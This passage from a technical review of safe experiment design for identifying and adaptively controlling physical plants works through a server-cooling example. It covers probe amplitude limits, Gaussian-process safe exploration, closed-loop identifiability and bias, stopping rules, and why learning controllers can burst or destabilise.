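The guarantee assumes a stable plant, constant coefficients and a correct prior. The stated probability is an average over the noise and over plants drawn from the prior, so the guarantee is weak for a particular plant that the prior makes very unlikely.

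In the example with two coefficients, suppose the engineer had chosen a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The initial ellipsoid would then limit the first coefficient to at most 1.30, but its true value is 1.5. Since each new set lies within the old one, more data can never bring the true model into the set. The estimate moves towards 1.5, but no sufficiently large ellipsoid around it fits within the old set, so the algorithm keeps enforcing the limit with models that are inconsistent with the data. A filter that clogs during the experiment can cause the same failure, because the true coefficients may then leave the set.

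If the covariance keeps shrinking but the algorithm hasn't replaced the ellipsoid for a long time, the prior is probably wrong or the plant has changed. An engineer can watch for this, but Liu and Khosravi's algorithm does not include such a check.

Assuming the wrong noise level also undermines the guarantee. If the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation and the data outweigh the prior, an ellipsoid meant to contain the true model with 99 per cent probability contains it only 68 per cent of the time with two coefficients, and almost never with 44. The output limit may still hold, since the true model can lie outside the ellipsoid in a direction that does not lead to a violation, but the stated probability is no longer valid.

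### Gaussian processes for nonlinear plants

When a plant is too nonlinear for these models, engineers can describe the unknown relationship with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements, it predicts the function's value at any other point, with a standard deviation that is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The engineer chooses a *kernel*, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are related, and therefore how smooth the function is.

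*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) uses two Gaussian processes, one for the plant's output and one for a safety value that is negative whenever the plant is unsafe. In a high-pressure fluid system, the safety value can be computed from the distance between the measured pressure and its maximum. The experiment begins with a few input sequences known to be safe. The algorithm then adds one section at a time, such as a ramp from the current input to a new one. It chooses the section with the most uncertain output predictions among those that keep the safety value non-negative throughout with probability at least 1 − α.

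The operator can set α by dividing a chosen total risk by the number of sections, N. A total risk of 5 per cent over 100 sections gives α = 0.05 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues add up the individual risks to prove that the chance of any unsafe point in these sections is then at most 5 per cent. Their proof assumes that the initial data are already sufficient to make the safety model's uncertainty estimates correct at every confidence level. This strong assumption has to hold even in regions that the plant hasn't yet visited, where the operator can't check it.

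In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) assume more knowledge of the plant, including a linear model and a controller that stabilises that model. They use a Gaussian process only to learn the difference between the linear model and the plant. To enforce safety, they use an energy function of the kind used earlier to bound the peak gain. At each step, the algorithm looks for the input closest to the stabilising controller's command that makes the energy fall by a set fraction for every difference within the Gaussian process's confidence band. The states from which such an input exists form the safe set, which can grow as the band narrows.

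If no such input exists, the algorithm relaxes the requirement at a penalty so that it can still produce a command. The guarantee doesn't cover the steps where this happens. It also applies to each step separately, so over a long run the operator has to divide the total risk among the steps.

The algorithm's formula includes an exploration reward based on the uncertainty at the present state. The input can't change the present state, so this term doesn't affect which input the algorithm chooses. In the two-variable test, the exploration came from a series of targets chosen partly for their uncertainty.

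### How a wrong kernel invalidates the probability

Tonini and colleagues measured how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in two simulated plants, one with a quadratic nonlinearity and one with three connected water tanks. In the table, the radial kernel assumes a very smooth function, the Matérn kernels allow rougher ones, and the polynomial kernel assumes a quadratic.

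| Kernel | Quadratic plant | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 34% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 27% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

The polynomial kernel matches the quadratic plant exactly but fell short on two of the tanks. Matérn 3/2 had the worst coverage on the quadratic plant and the best on the tanks. A kernel could also predict well but give intervals that were too narrow. On the quadratic plant, the radial kernel explained 91 per cent of the variation, but its typical error was about five times its average predicted standard deviation.

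Tonini and colleagues suggest widening the intervals until they cover 95 per cent of held-out data. This helps in the region where those data were collected, but exploration soon takes the system outside it.

During the first 3 of 12 rounds of exploration on the quadratic plant, the intervals covered only 37 per cent of the test points. From the fourth round on, they covered every point, and by the end the safe set had grown by 28 per cent. The plant never broke a limit, even in the rounds when the assumption behind the guarantee was false. The conservative one-step bound may have compensated for the narrow intervals, so the absence of violations isn't good evidence that the stated probability was right.

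The three-tank test is also weak evidence. The levels had to stay between 45 and 87 per cent. Without the safety condition, one level fell briefly to 44.8 per cent while following a target of 45.2 per cent, and with it there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds. The violation without the condition was so small that the test could show little improvement.

Fitting a Gaussian process can also take too long, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. With only 200 measurements from the tanks, the full model took an average of 66.5 seconds, while the plant was sampled every second. An approximation that summarises the data with 20 representative points took 0.03 seconds and kept 94.5 per cent coverage on average, but only 83.5 per cent in the second tank. When the same approximation was used on the quadratic plant, coverage was 5 per cent.

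### Comparing the methods

| | Lu and colleagues | Liu and Khosravi | Tonini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Stable linear plant, a safe action and a small safe region around it | Stable linear plant, a correct prior and the noise level | A linear model, a stabilising controller and a suitable kernel |
| Guarantee | None strict, since the search can miss the worst case | Noise-free output within its limit throughout, with a chosen probability | State within its limits at each step, with a chosen probability |
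| Computation | Repeated search for each ball, between sequences | 0.26 s per sample with two coefficients | 66.5 s for the full model of the tanks, 0.03 s for the approximation |
| Evidence | One simulated cooling unit, safety checked without noise | Simulations, safety shown for one run | Two simulated plants, no violations |

Liu and Khosravi offer the strongest guarantee for a linear plant. Their method can be unsafe if the prior is too narrow, but a prior that is too wide only adds time. If an operator can't defend any prior but knows a safe action, the method of Lu and colleagues is a reasonable way to expand from it, with an added margin for noise. A Gaussian process justifies its extra assumptions only if the plant's nonlinearity matters within the range of the experiment.

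All three methods choose the plant's whole input, so the operator has to give a new algorithm full control of the plant when the model is least accurate. Many operators would rather keep the existing controller and add a probe. They can still use a set of plausible models by holding each probe to the tightest limit that any model in the set requires, as Hägg and colleagues did with their water tanks.

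## Checking that a limited experiment can teach enough, and when to stop it

A safe amplitude limits how far the probe moves the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineer can identify the plant from the record. In the running example, no amount of data recorded without a probe is enough. The data determine only a − 0.8b, the factor by which the loop multiplies each error, so three very different plants fit them equally well.

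| a | b | Factor under the present gain, 0.8 | Factor under a gain of 2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.17 |

An engineer who concluded that the plant was the one in the middle row would choose a gain of 2.47, because it cancels each error in a single sample. If the plant were really the one in the last row, that gain would make every error grow by 17 per cent per sample. A controller that retunes itself on such data runs the same risk.

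A record is *informative* for a class of models if no two different models in the class predict it equally well. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analyze the general form of this example and point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help. They also show that, with a fixed linear controller and no probe, nobody can test afterwards whether the record was informative, because the answer depends on how many coefficients the true plant has, which the engineer has to know beforehand.

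Noise keeps the plant's input varying, but every variation is an exact multiple of the output. Hu and colleagues note in the first version of their paper that data collected under proportional feedback can be uninformative even when the input is rich.

Gustavsson and colleagues mention switching between two proportional gains as a remedy. If the cooling controller ran at 0.8 and then at 0.4, the two records would give a − 0.8b = 0.5 and a − 0.4b = 0.7, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. But switching gains is a slow way to learn b. With 200 samples at each gain, the standard error of b is 0.2, whereas a binary probe of only 0.047 reduces it to 0.03 in the same time.

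### When the controller's structure is enough

If the command took two extra samples to reach the plant, the loop without a probe would be y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) − 0.4 y(t−2). An engineer who knew the delay could then estimate the two coefficients separately. A more complex controller can also make this possible.

Hu and colleagues turn this into a count. Write the controller as L/M, as before, and take the case C = 1. If two models fit the record without a probe equally well, then

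(A₂ − A₁)M + (B₂ − B₁)L = 0,

with any delay included in B. L and M have no common factor, so A₂ − A₁ = TL and B₂ − B₁ = −TM for some polynomial T. Every non-zero T gives another plant that fits the same record. But TL and TM also have to fit within the orders of the model class, and a long delay or a complex controller leaves no room for them. The highest degree that T could have is

γ = n_p + min(n_a − n_ℓ − n_d, n_b − n_m),

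where the n's with subscripts a, b, ℓ and m are the orders of A, B, L and M, and n_d is the extra delay. The term n_p allows for factors that the noise polynomial C may share with the closed loop, and is zero when C = 1. If γ is negative, the data are informative without a probe.

In the running example, n_a = n_b = 1 and everything else is zero, so γ = 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. With two extra samples of delay, γ = −1. This second result relies on the engineer knowing the delay. If the model class also allowed the command to have an immediate effect, the engineer would again be unable to separate that effect's coefficient from a. Hu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the delay, so its model class is larger than the one used in the theorem.

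The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the cooling controller that also acts on the accumulated error, γ = 0, but the data are still informative because the accumulated error is not a multiple of the present error. They are so weakly informative, however, that without a probe this loop would need about 7,500 samples, or 62 hours, to reduce the standard error of b to 0.02. A fast binary probe of 0.15 under the original controller achieves the same standard error in 50 minutes.

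### How rich the probe must be

When γ is zero or more, a probe can supply what is missing. A signal is *persistently exciting* of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A single sinusoid has order 2, and the binary sequence that repeats after 127 samples has order 127.

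Hu and colleagues prove that the data are informative if the order of the probe is greater than γ. The running example therefore needs order 2, which nearly any varying probe has. This condition too is only sufficient, and a constant probe could be enough here. It shifts the average output, and the engineer can calculate b from the size of the shift if nothing else has shifted the average. If warmer water from the chiller adds an unnoticed 0.02 to every sample, an engineer using a constant probe of 0.15 would estimate b as 0.63 instead of 0.5. The engineer can avoid this mistake by varying the probe and also estimating a constant offset.

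Hu and colleagues write that order 3 is enough for their first simulated plant, where γ = 3, although their theorem requires an order above 3. The higher order is safer for this plant because a controller that accumulates errors cancels any constant part of the probe.

The theorem does not require the probe to be independent of the noise, which matters because a probe designed one sample at a time reacts to noisy measurements. The probe only has to be bounded and take discrete values, which filtered noise with a continuous distribution almost never does. The paper's design provides excitation of every order as long as each of its two candidate values always has some minimum chance of being chosen.

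### Bias from feedback

Even informative data can give wrong answers if the engineer analyses them as though there were no feedback. The obvious way to estimate a plant's response at some frequency is to divide the output by the input there. In the running example without a probe, this gives −1/0.8 = −1.25 at every frequency. As Gustavsson and colleagues warn, this is the inverse of the feedback rule, so the engineer learns nothing about the plant from it. The plant's true steady gain is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = +5, so the estimate is wrong in both sign and size.

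A probe reduces the error but does not remove it. With a fast binary probe of 0.15, the same division gives a steady gain of about 0.5, a tenth of the true value. Collecting more data does not correct this estimate, because the error is a *bias*. It arises because the controller responds to noise in the output, which makes the input correlated with the noise. Abdalmoaty (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, describes this correlation as one of the central problems of the field and sorts the remedies into three groups.

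The *direct method* fits a model to the plant's recorded input and output and relies on a model of the noise to account for the correlation. In the running example, least squares works because e(t+1) arrives after both y(t) and u(t). Hu and colleagues use a direct method. However, a wrong noise model can bias the estimate of the plant. In *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, Ljung and Forssell (1999) analyse this bias and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it.

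The *indirect method* first identifies the closed loop from the probe to the output, then calculates the plant from that result and the controller. Here, the first step gives a loop factor of 0.5 and b = 0.5, so a = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Because the probe is unrelated to the noise, the estimates in a linear loop converge to the true values whatever the noise spectrum, given a suitable model class and enough excitation, as *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes. In a nonlinear loop, some bias remains. The method also needs the exact controller, a drawback that Pelckmans (2010) points out. If a technician had lowered the gain to 0.4 without recording it, the loop factor would be 0.7, and the engineer would calculate a = 1.1 and wrongly conclude that the plant was unstable.

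The *joint input-output method* measures how the plant's input and output each respond to the probe, then divides the output response by the input response. A steady probe of 1 raises the output by 1 and the plant's total input by 0.2, which gives the correct gain of 5. The engineer does not need to know the controller, but has to measure a small change in the input accurately. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) classes this method as indirect and compares it with the direct calculation on an example, where only the direct estimate has a significant bias.

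*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) places these methods in a single framework, in which they all compare predictions with measurements but parameterise the model differently. For a loop with a well-documented linear controller, the indirect method is a useful check on the direct one. If their estimates differ by more than their standard errors, either the noise model or the controller's documentation is probably wrong.

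### Why closed-loop data can suit control design better

Feedback hides some properties of the plant, but a new controller may not depend on them. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, judge an experiment by how close the output under the resulting controller is to the output under the ideal controller, which an engineer could design only with perfect knowledge of the plant. For a fixed number of samples, the difference is smallest when the data come from a closed loop with a particular controller. For two common design methods, that controller is the ideal one.

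If the new cooling controller is meant to cancel each error in one sample, its ideal gain is a/b = 1.8. A gain calculated from estimates leaves a small fraction of each error behind, and that fraction depends only on the estimation error in a − 1.8b. Running the loop with a gain of 1.8 reveals exactly this combination. The table gives the typical fraction left after 100 samples with a fast binary probe and a deviation limit of 0.15.

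| Controller during the experiment | Largest safe probe | Fraction of each error left by the new controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| u = −0.8y | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| u = −1.8y | 0.30 | 0.020 |

Most of the advantage here comes from the larger probe that feedback permits. With a probe of 0.15 in all three cases, the fractions would be 0.040, 0.038 and 0.037.

Nobody can run the ideal controller before identifying the plant, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose collecting part of the data without feedback, designing a controller from it, and collecting the rest with that controller running. They prove that, given enough data, this works better than a single open-loop experiment of the same total length. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true plant, that the engineer uses the direct method, and that the controller depends smoothly on the model at each frequency.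 Some widely used design methods do not meet the last condition.

### The price of a tight limit

A smaller deviation limit makes the experiment longer. With a fast binary probe of amplitude D, the standard error of b after n samples is 0.03/(D√n). The variance is inversely proportional to the probe's power times the duration, so if the deviation is halved, reaching the same standard error takes four times as long.

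| Deviation limit | Samples for a standard error of 0.02 in b | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 0.075 | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.0375 | 1,600 | 13 hours 20 minutes |

The sum of the squared deviations is the same in every row. A tighter limit spreads the disturbance over a longer time without reducing this total, so it protects against alarms but not against damage that accumulates with the square of the deviation. Halving the limit also quadruples the number of valve movements, though each is half as large.

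The rule applies to what can be learned only from the probe. Noise already provides information about a − 0.8b, so a smaller probe barely slows the estimation of that combination. The rule also assumes that the plant stays the same, which is less plausible over 13 hours than over one. If the plant changes, the estimate averages over different plants.

### When to stop

Once the estimates are good enough, further probing disturbs the plant for nothing. In their first version, Hu and colleagues suggest tracking the error in the *static gain*, which is the steady change in output per unit of steady input:

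G₀ = (sum of the coefficients of B) / (sum of the coefficients of A, including the leading 1).

The algorithm already maintains a covariance matrix for the estimates. A first-order approximation turns it into a standard error s for G₀, and the operator watches

ρ = (2/√α) × s / |G₀| × 100.

By Chebyshev's inequality, an unbiased estimate lies within s/√α of the true value with probability at least 1 − α, so ρ is the full width of that interval as a percentage of the estimate. Hu and colleagues used α = 0.10, which makes ρ 6.3 times the relative standard error, so a ρ of 5 per cent means a relative standard error of 0.8 per cent. In their simulation of the first plant, ρ fell to a few per cent after about 5 seconds, or 500 samples.

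The same measure would be a poor choice for the running example, whose static gain is b/(1 − a). Because 1 − a is only 0.1, small errors in a cause large errors in the gain. After 100 samples with a fast binary probe of 0.15, the standard error of the gain is 1.9 and ρ is about 240 per cent. Reducing ρ to 5 per cent would take about 229,000 samples, or 80 days. Even a constant probe, which is best for estimating the gain, would take three weeks.

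But after those first 100 samples, the engineer can design a controller that leaves only about 4 per cent of each error, which keeps the output variance less than 0.2 per cent above the minimum. If the purpose of the experiment is to design that controller, the experiment can end after 50 minutes. Hu and colleagues note that other measures can be derived in the same way, and the most useful one is usually the predicted performance of the new controller. Bombois and colleagues require the new controller to meet its specification for every model in the confidence region, and this requirement works as a stopping rule of this kind.

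An engineer can also stop too early. The calculated covariance depends partly on the algorithm's starting value. If the matrix R starts as the identity and the noise is 0.03, every coefficient has a calculated standard error of 0.03 before any data arrive. In the running example without a probe, the calculated error in b would be about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the data contain no information about b on its own. Starting with a much larger R prevents this. A rule that checks ρ at every sample may also stop on a lucky fluctuation, so waiting until ρ has stayed below the threshold for a while is safer.

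### When no safe experiment is enough

In some plants, a longer experiment cannot make up for a smaller probe, because every informative input permanently uses up part of a safety margin. The calculations so far assume that it can, so they do not apply to these plants. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies this case for controllers that must satisfy the same safety guarantee under every model that is plausible at the start.

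Suppose two models are plausible and call for different actions. *Commitment* is the first action after which no safe continuation exists under one of the models. The controller needs its evidence against that model before it commits, because later measurements come too late to justify the action. Saligrama measures this evidence in *nats*, by how much the two models differ in their predictions of the record up to commitment. To keep the probability of a wrong commitment below η while still committing reliably when it is right, a controller needs about ln(1/η) nats.

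In this example, a device earns a reward each round equal to its command u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The device starts with a thermal headroom of 10, and each command uses up θu² of it, where the wear parameter θ is 0 if the device is healthy and 1 if it is worn. The controller measures only θu plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

As long as the device might be worn, the squares of all the commands can add up to at most 10. A command of size u provides u²/2 nats of information, so the controller can gather at most 5 nats before it commits. Ten rounds at full command yield the same amount as 1,000 rounds at a tenth of it. In Saligrama, the permitted risk shrinks as one over the square of the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the risk is one in a million, and the controller needs 2 ln 1000, or about 14 nats. For 10,000 rounds, it needs about 18 nats but can still gather at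 most 5.

A controller could earn a reward of 1,000 over 1,000 rounds on a healthy device, but at most 100 if it never rules out wear. The simplest form of Saligrama's bound shows only that a safe controller loses at least about 0.3 per cent of this difference. With Gaussian noise, the real loss is much larger, because even the best possible test would rule out wear in only about 6 per cent of runs on a healthy device. A safe controller's expected reward is therefore at most about 150.

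Much of this depends on the risk level being strict. An operator who accepts a 1 per cent chance of damaging a worn device could clear a healthy one in about 80 per cent of runs with the same 5 nats. The impossibility result applies to operators whose tolerance for risk has to shrink as the operation gets longer.

Saligrama proves a similar result for a linear control problem in which one of two inputs draws on a hidden margin and the controller doesn't know which. Even perfect measurements of the controlled output do not help there, because the margin affects a different signal.

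The cooling loop avoids this problem because its deviation decays after each probe, making the allowance available again. Suppose the engineer knows a − 0.8b and must determine whether b is 0.5 or 0.3. A probe of 0.1 provides 0.22 nats of information per sample, and reaching 14 nats takes about half an hour.

If the thermal device regains 0.1 units of headroom each round, the controller can gather 14 nats in under 200 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining headroom directly, with the same noise, can also provide enough information. Suppose the controller uses 1 of its 10 units on a test. In a worn device, the headroom stays 1 unit lower, and about 28 further readings at zero command are enough to detect the drop.

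For the general case, Saligrama gives a sufficient condition for recovery, which requires a safe, informative, repeatable experiment that returns the plant to a state from which the next experiment is also safe. The loss from using a cautious estimate must also shrink as the estimate improves. In the example, a vehicle with unknown brakes approaches a wall, stops, and starts again from the same place. Each stop measures the brakes without using anything up. A controller that chooses its speed from the lower end of a confidence interval stays safe with the chosen probability, and its average loss per run tends to zero. A controller that uses the best estimate instead hits the wall in half of all runs, and more measurements make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. The proof covers only a single unknown number for which the engineer knows whether a high or low estimate is cautious.

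Limited evidence can be useful when it rules out some possibilities. In one of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is drifting towards its limit, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. On average, it narrows the candidates to 3.6, which recovers 28 per cent of the difference in reward between guarding all eight and knowing which one is drifting. In 100,000 runs, it never ruled out the drifting component.

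## Why the bound fails when the controller itself learns

The peak-gain bound requires that the loop is linear, that the engineer knows the controller's rule, that the loop is stable under every model not yet ruled out, and that the actuator carries out every command. Learning can violate all of these conditions, even if the plant is linear and never changes.

### The probe changes the controller

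Let k be the controller's gain at some moment in the nominal run, and k′ its gain at the same moment in the run with the probe. In the running example, subtracting one run from the other now gives

δ(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5k′) δ(t) + 0.5 d(t) − 0.5 (k′ − k) y(t).

With a fixed controller, k′ equals k and the last term vanishes. A learning controller keeps the nominal output y in the equation, so noise, disturbances and set-point changes all affect the deviation. The last term also remains after the probe ends, for as long as the two gains differ.

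The deviation also stops being proportional to the probe. Suppose long records have established that a − 0.8b = 0.5, and the controller starts with an estimate of 0.3 for b, with a standard error of 0.1. It applies a single probe while its gain is still 0.8, updates its estimate of b from the response, and switches to the gain that would cancel each error in one sample. The first noise value is 0.03 and the later ones are zero. Without the probe, the new gain would be 2.47.

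| Probe | Deviation after one sample | New estimate of b | New gain | Deviation after two samples | The same with the gain fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.23 | −0.007 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2.03 | −0.005 | 0.050 |
| −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.32 | 2.39 | 0.030 | −0.050 |

With the fixed gain, doubling the probe doubles the deviation and reversing the probe reverses it. When the controller learns, doubling the probe makes the second deviation smaller, and reversing the probe makes the second deviation six times as large. A different noise value would change these figures. Because the effects of probes no longer add up, an engineer can't predict the response to one probe by scaling the measured response to another, smaller one.

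A fixed linear loop is stable or unstable regardless of its inputs. But Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, stress that an adaptive loop around a linear plant can be stable with one set-point or disturbance and unstable with another.

The deviation is also a poor measure of harm once the controller learns. Suppose probing leads the controller to raise its gain from 0.8 to 1.8, and warmer water adds 0.02 to every sample. The output then settles 0.02 above its set-point instead of 0.04. This is an improvement, but the deviation is −0.02 for as long as the warm water lasts. An output limit therefore makes more sense for a learning controller than a deviation limit.

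One substitute for the bound is to simulate the learning as well as the plant. In *Confidence Regions for Predictions of Online Learning-Based Control*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2020) treat the input as a function of everything measured so far. They draw many possible plants from a Gaussian process, let the controller learn on each one, and enclose the resulting trajectories in an ellipsoid. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, most of 100 runs of the true system stayed inside the ellipsoid.

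The example doesn't show that the stated probability is right. Capone and colleagues used 100 sampled trajectories and a radius of 10. Each trajectory contains 400 numbers (four state variables over 100 steps), and the inequality behind their theorem gives no guarantee at those settings. For 95 per cent confidence, it would require more than 8,000 samples and a radius above 89.

### Retuning on uninformative data

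Records without a probe fit every model in which a − 0.8b = 0.5. Suppose the controller settles on one of these models, with a = 0.66 and b = 0.2. The gain that cancels each error in this model is 0.66/0.2 = 3.3. On the true plant, that gain multiplies each error by 0.9 − 0.5 × 3.3 = −0.75. The loop is still stable, but its peak gain is 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2 instead of 1, so a probe of 0.15 can move the output by 0.30.

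The worst probe pattern also changes. The alternating probe, which disturbed the output least under the original controller, now disturbs it most, and the disturbance builds up to twice the probe's amplitude. An engineer who chose a fast binary probe for its small effect on the output would now have the wrong signal.

Recomputing the bound from the new model makes matters worse. In that model, the retuned loop has a peak gain of 0.2, so a deviation limit of 0.15 appears to allow a probe of 0.75. On the true plant, that probe could cause a deviation of 1.5, ten times the limit.

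The estimate a = 0.58 and b = 0.1 fits the old records equally well. It gives a gain of 5.8, which multiplies the deviation by −2 at every step. Any estimate of b between −0.5 and 0.17 that fits the records leads to an unstable loop, and the prediction errors don't show this. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) also notes that, in adaptive control generally, a small prediction error need not mean a small parameter error.

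Higher gains also require more actuator range. With a gain of 3.3, the range needed for a probe of 0.15 and ordinary noise rises from 0.35 to 1.6 on either side of the usual command. An actuator that was large enough for the original experiment may therefore saturate after retuning.

On the server floor that Lazic and colleagues ran, the controller built on ordinary records had the largest steady-state error, but the loop did not become unstable. The unstable gains above come from calculations on a model.

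*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) emphasises that an adaptive controller can bring the output error to zero without ever finding the plant's true parameters. The usual proof combines the output error and the parameter error in one energy function, then chooses an update rule that never increases it. But the initial energy includes the initial parameter error, so the proof allows a large output error before the output settles. The proof also assumes that the engineer knows the plant's order and the sign of its gain.

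### Why adaptive controllers burst

A controller that keeps learning can run quietly for a long time, oscillate violently for a short time, and then become quiet again. Engineers call this *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that it can occur with several well-known identification algorithms.

In the running example, a burst could begin with a quiet loop, whose data determine only one combination of a and b. Noise and small disturbances move the estimate among the models that fit, and a forgetting factor discards any older data that could have held it in place. The output looks normal until the estimate reaches a region where the gain is too high. If the gain becomes 5.8 when the output is 0.03 from its set-point, the error doubles at each sample, to 0.06, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.48, and passes the alarm level of 0.25 after four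 samples, or two minutes.

The burst then provides the missing data. The quiet record gave a − 0.8b = 0.5, and the growing oscillation gives a − 5.8b = −2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. The large swings also stand out from the noise. If the quiet record has fixed the first combination accurately, those four samples reduce the standard error of b to about 0.022. By comparison, a fast binary probe of 0.15 needs 50 minutes to reduce it to 0.020.

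With good estimates, the controller returns to a sensible gain and the loop settles. If the algorithm keeps forgetting old data, the cycle can start again.

The actuator's range affects how large a burst becomes. Because this plant is stable without its controller, a range of 0.35 would limit the oscillation at a gain of 5.8 to about 0.09, apart from noise. With a range of 1, the oscillation would reach 0.26 and set off the alarm. If the plant amplified its own errors, the actuator's range would not limit the oscillation in this way.

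In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström, one of the inventors of the relay test, reduces the mechanism to a single unknown parameter. The plant is

y(t+1) = θ y(t) + c + u(t),

where c is a constant disturbance that the controller's model leaves out. The controller estimates θ and sets u(t) = −θ̂ y(t) + y₀ to hold the output at y₀. In equilibrium, the output is exactly y₀ but the estimate is θ + c/y₀. With θ = 1.5, c = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the controller holds its output perfectly with an estimate of 2.4.

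At this equilibrium, the loop multiplies a small output error by −c/y₀, or −0.9. With Åström's estimator settings, the equilibrium is stable if c is below about 0.95. For a larger c, small oscillations grow. As the output swings further from zero, the constant c becomes smaller relative to θy, so the new data move the estimate back towards 1.5. The oscillation dies down, the estimate drifts up again, and the oscillation returns. Åström's simulation of the unstable case shows these repeated bursts.

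Random noise can also cause bursts, because adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's gains. In Åström's simplest model, noise acts on both the loop's output and the rate at which the loop settles. The output has a fat-tailed distribution, and its variance is infinite if the noise in the rate is strong enough.

This undermines the noise share of the budget described earlier. In Åström's model with independent noises, at half the intensity that makes the variance infinite, one sample in 144 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in 740 for Gaussian noise.

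A drifting estimate can cause a burst even if no controller uses it. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) simulates a common method that estimates a plant's state and an unknown parameter together. The parameter estimate drifts while the data are uninformative, and the error in the estimated state jumps each time informative data return. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* derives a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of identification algorithms when excitation is insufficient and perturbations are present.

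### Switching between stable controllers

The loop can become unstable if the learning algorithm switches between controllers too quickly, even if every controller it might choose would be stable on the true plant. This can happen in a plant with two state variables, but not in one with a single state variable and proportional control, because multiplying factors smaller than one always gives a factor smaller than one.

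Consider two server rooms, each with its own cooling unit, and let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of their temperatures. The algorithm alternates between two controllers whose closed-loop matrices are [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and [0.5 0; 2 0.5], with a semicolon between the rows. Under the first controller,

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 2 x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t),

and under the second,

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 2 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t).

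Each controller halves both deviations at every step but also adds twice one room's deviation to the other's. If either controller stays in place, both deviations eventually disappear.

Suppose the deviation is 0.1 in the first room and zero in the second. One step with the second controller changes these to 0.05 and 0.20, and one step with the first controller then changes them to 0.425 and 0.10. Repeating this pair of steps multiplies the deviations by about 4.5 each time.

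The remedy is to keep each controller in place for longer, so that its deviations shrink before the next switch.

| Samples with each controller | Long-run growth factor per full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Holding each controller for five samples, or two and a half minutes with 30-second sampling, is enough for stability, but four samples is just too short. Even with five, the initial deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.2 before it starts to shrink, so stability alone does not keep the deviations small.

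The stored-energy argument used earlier to bound the peak gain also explains the holding time. If the same energy function decreased under both controllers, no switching pattern could make the deviations grow. These controllers share no such function, so a switch can leave the system with high energy as measured by the new controller's own function. Keeping each controller in place for the holding time lets this energy fall by more than the next switch adds.

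The engineer needs the closed-loop matrices to calculate a safe holding time, and these again depend on the unknown plant. The example shows that checking the controllers one at a time is not enough, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm would alternate in this way.

### The examples of Rohrs and colleagues

In the examples so far, the controller has the right type of model but the wrong coefficients. Rohrs and colleagues studied *unmodelled dynamics*, which are responses of the real plant that no model in the controller's class can represent.

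Their main example uses model reference adaptive control. In this method, the controller compares the plant's output with that of a reference model and adjusts its own gains to reduce the difference. It has one gain for the set-point and another for the measured output. The design assumes a plant with a single slow response, 2/(s+1), where s is the continuous-time counterpart of the shift operator. The simulated plant was

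2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor represents a fast, well-damped response that the design leaves out. This response has little effect at low gains, and the loop was stable at the starting settings. The results depended on what entered the loop after that.

| Set-point | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
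| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | Settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the unmodelled response delays a sinusoid by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, so feedback that should oppose the oscillation reinforces it. At 8 radians per second, the delay is only 133 degrees, and the loop could settle when the sinusoid came from the set-point.

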